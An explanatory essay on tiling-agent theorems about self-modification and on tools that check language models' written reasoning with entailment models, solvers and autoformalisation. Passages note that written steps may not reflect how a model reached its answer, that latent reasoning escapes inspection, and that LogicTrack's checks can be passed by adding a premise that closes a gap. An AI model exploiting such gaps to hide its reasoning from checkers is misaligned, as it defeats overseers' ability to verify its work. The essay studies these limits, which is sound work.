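The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses a complete plan at the start, with a response to every possible observation. If the plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then for any plan that includes self-modification, an equally valuable plan produces the same behaviour without it. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, although it may be indifferent. But the agent makes only one decision, so nothing in this setting resembles one agent trusting another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked for results in which an agent trusts a successor whose actions it can't predict.

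Demski and colleagues therefore turn to agents that choose one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it will press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. It could gain by changing how it makes decisions, so any theorem has to exclude such cases. One of their theorems excludes them by assuming that if a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that plan is too, considered separately. They admit that this amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

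In their best theorem, the agent has something to reason about. For example, a robot will choose between two roads this afternoon, but this morning it could rewire itself so that it has to take the coast road.

1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to, and then taking the coast road anyway. (Fairness)
2. This is worth no more than taking whichever particular road now looks best.
3. That is worth no more than taking whichever road its decision procedure will select. (Faith in its own choice)
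4. The robot already knows that it will take the road its procedure selects, so line 3 describes the value of leaving itself alone.

Rewiring is therefore no better than not rewiring. The robot doesn't need to know which road it will take. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and doesn't trigger others. And the robot has to be certain that the road that looks best on its own will also be best combined with this morning's choice.

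Most of the trust comes from line 3. Suppose the robot now values the coast road at 70 and the mountain road at 60, but values "whichever road I select" at only 65 because it suspects it will choose badly. It will then prefer to rewire itself. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the robot values its future choice at 70 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and regard it as close to assuming that the robot can predict itself.

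A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, covers the case where the assumption is only approximately true. An error at line 3 passes through the rest of the proof without growing. If the robot undervalues its future choice by at most 5, it never prefers self-modification by more than 5. For the preference to disappear, the error has to shrink to zero as the robot learns, uniformly for every response the robot could modify.

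The robot must also reason about its own expectations. The 2013 approach to probability could make this reasoning consistent, but Demski and colleagues point out that computing it isn't feasible. They would prefer to build on logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them with more computing time. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to follow its earliest preferences. Demski and colleagues have conjectures about how to fix this but no theorem.

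Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that the agent does not modify itself. An agent with poor judgement can satisfy line 3 by overestimating its own choices, so we would need some other reason to think its choices are good.

### Trust held outside the logic

The LessWrong forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent does not need to prove its logic sound. The symbols of a formal system have no meaning until someone connects them to the world, and whether the theorems are true depends on that connection. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason from them without error and still reach false conclusions about a real game. Since no agent can establish the connection by proof alone, any agent that uses logic must already believe that it holds. The post proposes keeping this belief outside the logic and revising it when experience contradicts it. The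 agent can then accept another agent's proof for the same reason it accepts its own.

This fits Carroll's story, in which the tortoise lacked a disposition to draw conclusions rather than another premise. But Demski objected in a comment on the post that an agent that reasons in S and also relies on the soundness of S is in effect using a stronger system. It can trust agents that use only S, but not agents that also rely on the soundness of S, so it can't trust itself. Adding the assumption that the stronger system is itself sound would normally make that system inconsistent. Demski also asked what the proposed agent would do differently. If it does nothing differently, Löb's theorem applies to it as before, however we interpret the theorem.

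The post's author replied that the second agent needn't believe S is sound, as long as it produces valid proofs in S. Demski later regretted insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

The reply works for an assistant that only proves theorems, but not for a line of agents that act. Suppose the designers let an agent build a successor once it has proved that all the successor's actions are provably safe in S. If the successor follows the same rule, it may build a third agent without having a proof in S that doing so is safe. The first agent then can't prove that all the successor's actions are provably safe, so the rule doesn't permit it to build that successor. The designers could write a broader rule, but the same problem would arise if the successor used that rule too. They can still decide to trust the whole line themselves, but then the agents rely on the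 designers' judgement rather than on their own proofs.

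## Checking the written reasoning of language models

Language models can write formal proofs, but most of their reasoning is in ordinary prose, which no kernel can check. Before giving an answer, a model often writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Several kinds of program are designed to find steps that don't follow. They use different standards for what follows, some much looser than truth-preservation.

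### What a reader would infer

The loosest standard is older than today's language models. From 2005, researchers ran textual entailment contests, in which programs had to decide whether a short text entailed a hypothesis. The organisers counted a hypothesis as entailed if a person reading the text would typically infer that it was most likely true. This is a sensible test for a search engine, which only has to find passages that support an answer.

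An argument can meet this standard even if its premises could be true and its conclusion false. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give this example:

- Sarah put on her running shoes. She stretched by the sidewalk. The sun was setting. Therefore, Sarah is going for an evening run.

They suggest that an entailment model, which scores whether a claim follows from given premises, might give this argument a score of 0.85. But Sarah might be going to the gym, and if we learned that she was, we would withdraw the conclusion, as with Tweety.

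Readers also reject some arguments that logicians count as valid. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, compare the two standards using patterns like these:

| Argument | Everyday judgement | Standard logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground gets wet. So the ground is wet. | accept | valid |
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | reject | valid |
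| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | reject | valid |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | accept | invalid |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | accept | invalid |
| It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. | reject | invalid |

They tested seven openly available models on 20 problems for each of ten patterns. The four models with special training in long reasoning did almost perfectly where the two standards agreed. Where the standards differed, these models tended to follow formal logic, and they accepted nearly every argument like the one about the blue car. Telling them to use common sense helped only partly, as two of the four then gave answers that matched formal logic about as often as everyday judgement.

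Experts in logic chose the problems, so the "everyday" column may not match what a survey of ordinary readers would find. But the experiment shows that asking a model whether a conclusion follows doesn't determine which standard the model will apply.

### Scoring steps with another model

The simplest checker is a second language model that judges each step. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three properties that such a judge might look for. A step is valid if it follows from the premises it cites, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies only one rule. A step can be valid without being relevant, or relevant without being atomic.

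GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on validity and atomicity were more than 98% accurate on 200 steps that people had labelled. This is good for a single step, but the chance of at least one wrong verdict grows with the length of the solution.

You and colleagues were concerned with what happens after a mistake. Suppose a problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and a model's solution goes wrong in three ways:

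- It copies the equation as x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. This step is ungrounded, because it doesn't match the problem.
- From this it derives 5x = 9x − 20. This step is invalid, because the last number should be 21.
- From this it derives x = 5. The algebra is correct, but the step has inherited the earlier errors. The right answer is 14.

The last step is a valid argument with a false premise. A judge that reads the whole solution may accept the step because it follows from the line above. You et al. want a checker to reject it, so their "sound step" is close to a logician's "sound argument", except that they assume the statements in the problem are true.

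Their method, ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), drops doubtful steps before it judges later ones:

1. Start with the statements given in the problem. If there is doubt about any of them, include each one with the probability that it is right.
2. Use the entailment model to score how well the statements kept so far support the next step.
3. Record the score, and keep the step as a premise with a probability equal to its score.
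4. Repeat 2 and 3 until the end of the solution.
5. Run the whole procedure N times and average the scores for each step.

For example, suppose the first step scores 0.9. The second scores 0.95 if the first is available as a premise and 0.1 if it isn't. Since about 90% of runs keep the first step, the second step's average will be close to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. In the algebra problem, a good entailment model would give the miscopied equation a score near 0. Almost every run would then drop it, so the later steps would have nothing to support them.

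The runs are a way of sampling, because there are too many combinations to try them all. Twenty doubtful steps can be kept or dropped in more than a million ways. You and colleagues prove that for a solution with m steps, it is enough to choose

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every step's average will then be within ε of the value that trying all the combinations would give. For 10 steps, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this takes log(400)/0.02, or 300 runs, where log is the natural logarithm. A solution with 1,000 steps needs only 530 runs. Halving ε multiplies the number of runs by four.

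By a standard result about averages, the chance that the average of N independent scores for a single step is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The chance that this happens for at least one of m steps is therefore at most 2me^(−2Nε²). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula.

The derivation holds whether or not the entailment model's scores are any good. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to "all whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals". Every run will record a 1, so ARES will correctly estimate the average score as 1 and report that the step is fine, even though the conclusion doesn't follow. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of that estimate. You and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated entailment model makes the scores unreliable, but "soundness guarantees" in their title could easily suggest more than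 they have proved.

How well ARES works therefore has to be measured experimentally. In tests on four collections of reasoning, You and colleagues used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to finding sound and unsound steps, so a checker can't score well by passing everything. ARES averaged 72.1% with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model and about 59% with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Collection (GPT-4o-mini) | ARES | Model judging the whole solution |
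| --- | --- | --- |
| PRMBench | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| DeltaBench | 70.8% | 38.1% |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3% | 62.8% |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3% | 53.0% |

ARES did best on ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues built to contain inherited errors. Each problem gives rules such as "from SG, derive C6", but omits one that the solution needs. In one example, step 7 derives SG using a nonexistent rule, and step 8 applies a real rule to SG. The model judge gave step 8 a score of 1, while ARES gave it 0. On solutions of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or above, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

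On PRMBench, the plain judge was slightly ahead of ARES with GPT-4o-mini, effectively a tie, and clearly ahead with Qwen3-4B (67.5% to 63.6%). You et al. note that inherited errors are less common in naturally occurring solutions and that human labelers don't always mark them. On DeltaBench, a simpler method that scores each step against everything before it, including the mistakes, came within a point of ARES. So dropping bad premises helps a lot when errors spread, but the evidence that it helps with ordinary solutions is mixed.

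### Using a solver

Another option is to replace the entailment model with a program that searches for a proof. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, do this while the model is still working on its answer. The model has to write each step in three parts:

- Context: Ann is a father.
- Explanation: Every father is a parent.
- Conclusion: Ann is a parent.

The explanation states background knowledge that people usually leave out, which turns an argument that is only materially valid into one that is valid by its form. GPT-4o-mini then translates the context, explanation and conclusion into a formal language, and the Z3 solver looks for a way to make the first two true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the translated conclusion follows by the truth-preservation standard.

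The system also checks the premises. Z3 tests whether they can all be true together, since contradictory premises would entail anything. GPT-4o-mini judges whether they fit the problem and whether the background knowledge is acceptable. The system combines the results into a score, and if the score is too low, the model tries the step again with feedback about what went wrong. After two failed attempts, the system keeps the better one and lets the model continue, so a finished solution can include steps that never passed.

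The explanation is the weak point, because any bad argument can be made valid by adding the right premise. If a model has inferred that all whales are mammals because whales and mammals both breathe air, it can add the true statement "all whales are mammals" as background knowledge, and Z3 will confirm that the conclusion follows. The model is instructed not to fill logical gaps in this way, but only the judge can enforce this, and the judge is instructed to be lenient and report only clear conflicts.

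Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight collections of problems. These are averages for four of the models, without LogicTrack and with it:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with every step verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

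The right-hand column improves much more, partly because it counts steps that pass the solver and LogicTrack makes the model rewrite steps until they pass. The gains in correct answers are better evidence that the reasoning improved, and they are small for three of these models.

On a set of tax law questions, Hu and colleagues also tried each half of the score alone. For GPT-4o-mini, checking only the premises raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, and using the whole score raised it by 12.9, so most of the improvement did not require testing whether any conclusion followed. The solver made a larger difference to the steps, 37% of which failed verification with the premise check alone, compared with 11% when the system used both halves.

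They then trained three models on about 6,000 examples, many of which included a rejected step and its correction. Llama's answer accuracy rose to 68.1%, well above what it achieved with the solver's help, but about 43% of its steps still failed the solver's verification, almost the same as before training.

### Following from which premises?

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, also use a theorem prover, but their system, MATP, checks finished solutions and tests whether each step follows from the premises of the original problem, whatever reason the model gave for it. Suppose the problem states that all whales are mammals, and the model "derives" this from the fact that whales and mammals both breathe air. MATP marks the step as correct because its conclusion is one of the premises.

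MATP then collects the correct steps that add something new and checks whether together they establish the answer. This check is meant to separate real proofs from lucky guesses. But as the paper describes it, a solution that stated only the right conclusion would also pass, because the conclusion follows from the premises and from itself.

Zheng and colleagues ran MATP on 10,830 solutions by ten models. They labelled the steps in a sample of tasks by hand, and on that sample MATP's macro-F1 averaged between 84% and 94% on each of the three sources of problems. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, when asked to judge the steps themselves, averaged between 38% and 61%. So a prover can be much better than a language model at deciding what follows from a long list of premises.

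The difficulty was translating the problems. MATP failed to analyse about 1% of solutions to problems in simple artificial English, but 32% of solutions to problems from FOLIO, a collection that people wrote in more natural language. MATP also needs the right answers in advance. If the prover's verdict on the final conclusion disagrees with the known answer, MATP treats the translation as wrong and tries again. This is fine for comparing models on a benchmark, but the check isn't available when nobody knows the answer.

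A narrower subject can avoid some of these problems. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) check reasoning about family relationships in stories against a table of permitted rules, such as that your father's sister is your aunt. A program learns the table from the models' own solutions, and Chen and Ma then check it against a reference table and add any missing entries. If a step contradicts the table, the program corrects it and the model continues from there. On the longest stories, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 60% to 75% and that of a small Qwen model from 19% to 62%. The program tests only steps whose combination of relationships is in the table.

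The bad argument about whales shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose a problem states only that all whales breathe air and that all mammals breathe air, and a model infers that all whales are mammals:

| Method | When a step passes | What happens to this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARES (You and colleagues) | The entailment model scores it highly, given the steps kept so far. | It depends on the entailment model, which may be influenced by the true conclusion. |
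| LogicTrack (Hu and colleagues) | It follows from the cited context and background knowledge. | It fails, unless the model adds a premise that closes the gap and the judge accepts it. |
| MATP (Zheng and colleagues) | It follows from the problem's premises. | It fails, because the premises leave the question open. |
| Reason Popper-ly (Chen and Ma) | It agrees with the table of rules. | The program leaves it unchecked, because the table covers only family relationships. |

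### Translations that hide mistakes

A solver never sees the English. It checks the output of autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal one. Suppose a model writes:

- The pump is broken or the valve is broken. Therefore, the valve is broken.

Suppose a model infers "the valve is broken" from "the pump is broken or the valve is broken". This is invalid, since the pump might be the only broken part. But if the translator turns "or" into "and", the solver correctly reports that the conclusion follows from the translated premise, and the bad step passes. Zheng and colleagues found this mistake in one of GPT-4o's translations, which turned a list of alternatives into a list of facts.

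Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues found a subtler case in *FaithformBench* (2026). They took a correct step about a number x for which 3ˣ = 5 and made it wrong by changing 45 to 51. A translator called Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but it made x a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise could never be true and anything followed from it, including the wrong result. Testing whether the premises can all be true, as LogicTrack does, should catch this mistake. It wouldn't catch the one about the pump, because both parts could be broken.

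Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a translator turns an invalid step into a provable statement. To measure how often this happens, they took steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and altered them in ways that usually made them wrong. They then translated both versions and tried to prove or refute each translation in Lean. If a prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had probably corrected the error.

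Eight translators were tested on a benchmark of 12,784 steps and altered counterparts. The four specially trained to translate mathematics all hid errors often, and the ones best at translating correct steps hid the most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2 hid errors much less often. One plausible reason is that developers have mostly judged translators on correct mathematics, where a provable translation is a good sign. It can be a bad sign in a checker, which is meant to find steps that can't be proved.

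The test can't detect every bad translation. A translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would get a perfect result, although its output would leave out the content of the original steps. The measured error rates are therefore lower limits. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) lists other possible mistakes, such as leaving out a premise or reversing the direction of an entailment. It describes models that learn to translate from the results of running Z3 on their attempts, after a filter has removed malformed and trivial ones. This makes the translations more reliable, but running a solver still doesn't show whether a well-formed, non-trivial problem matches what the writer meant.

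### Validity and plausibility

A checker that relies on a language model's judgement is also subject to any mistakes the model makes about validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) examines an error that psychologists had already found in people, who are more inclined to call an argument valid if they believe its conclusion.

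They used 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion like the one about whales. Half had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". Both halves included valid and invalid arguments. Ten models had to say whether each argument was valid. These are the results for one of them, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Correct when answering at once | Correct when reasoning first |
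| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 68% | 87% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, it correctly judged about 100% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions but only 61% of those with implausible ones, a gap of 39 points. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was implausible and 68% when it was plausible, a gap of 30 points. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias by averaging the two gaps. The unrounded figures give 0.348, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that plausibility decides every verdict. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the bias fell to 0.096.

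For each argument, the researchers then recorded the model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. They averaged the activations over the arguments the model classified as valid, did the same for those it classified as invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction in activation space that runs from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, using single statements.

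The two directions were similar, scoring about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the validity direction's similarity to the directions for two unrelated distinctions was below 0.2 in absolute value. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to show more bias. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activations while it judged an argument could change its verdict from invalid to valid. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that a signal about truth can affect judgements of validity.

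Finally, they tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activations during the truth task from those during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. At the layer where this worked best, Qwen2.5-32B's bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made almost as many mistakes, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was true.

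Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training data, though they didn't test this. Most written arguments have true premises, so a model is rarely trained on a valid argument for a false conclusion, such as the earlier one about sharks.

Writing out its reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from judging an argument by the plausibility of its conclusion. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often show this bias even after reasoning step by step with instructions to ignore whether the statements are realistic. The written steps look logical but support the verdict that the conclusion's plausibility suggested. Ozeki and colleagues, by contrast, found that models specially trained in reasoning follow formal rules even when the results look absurd. The studies used different models and kinds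 of argument, so both findings may be right, and a checker's developers would need to test their own model for both problems.

Adding a solver may not remove this bias, even though a solver ignores what an argument is about. One of the collections that Hu and colleagues used comes from a contest about separating an argument's form from its content. On that collection, only one of the seven models gave more correct answers with LogicTrack, while two stayed the same and four got slightly worse. A language model still wrote the steps, translated them and chose the final answer, so its bias could affect any of those stages.

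### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

All these methods check only the text a model writes. When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of science questions, it answered 88% of them correctly without writing any steps, so LogicTrack had nothing to verify. The solver could not check whatever process inside the model produced those answers.

Even when a model writes out its steps, they may not be what led to its answer. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona was not big. It proved that Anne was big and then gave the right answer about Fiona. In another, GPT-4o worked out that Bob was white and then gave the wrong answer to the question. Every step in both solutions was correct. Checking whether the steps support the answer exposes cases like these, but it can't show how the model reached its answer.

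Some researchers are moving reasoning out of the text. In latent reasoning, a model passes strings of numbers instead of words from one step to the next, which saves time and might let it consider several possibilities at once. People can't read these steps, and no program can translate them into logic as it would a sentence. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, Seddik and Fard (2026) propose testing whether a latent step can be swapped for the written reasoning it replaces without changing the model's next words. Of the six methods they tried, the three that need no extra training failed this test and three others, and their latent steps did not contain the reasoning they were supposed to replace. The three trained methods generally did better. Passing the test would show that a latent step has the same effect as the written reasoning, including the effect of any mistakes in it.
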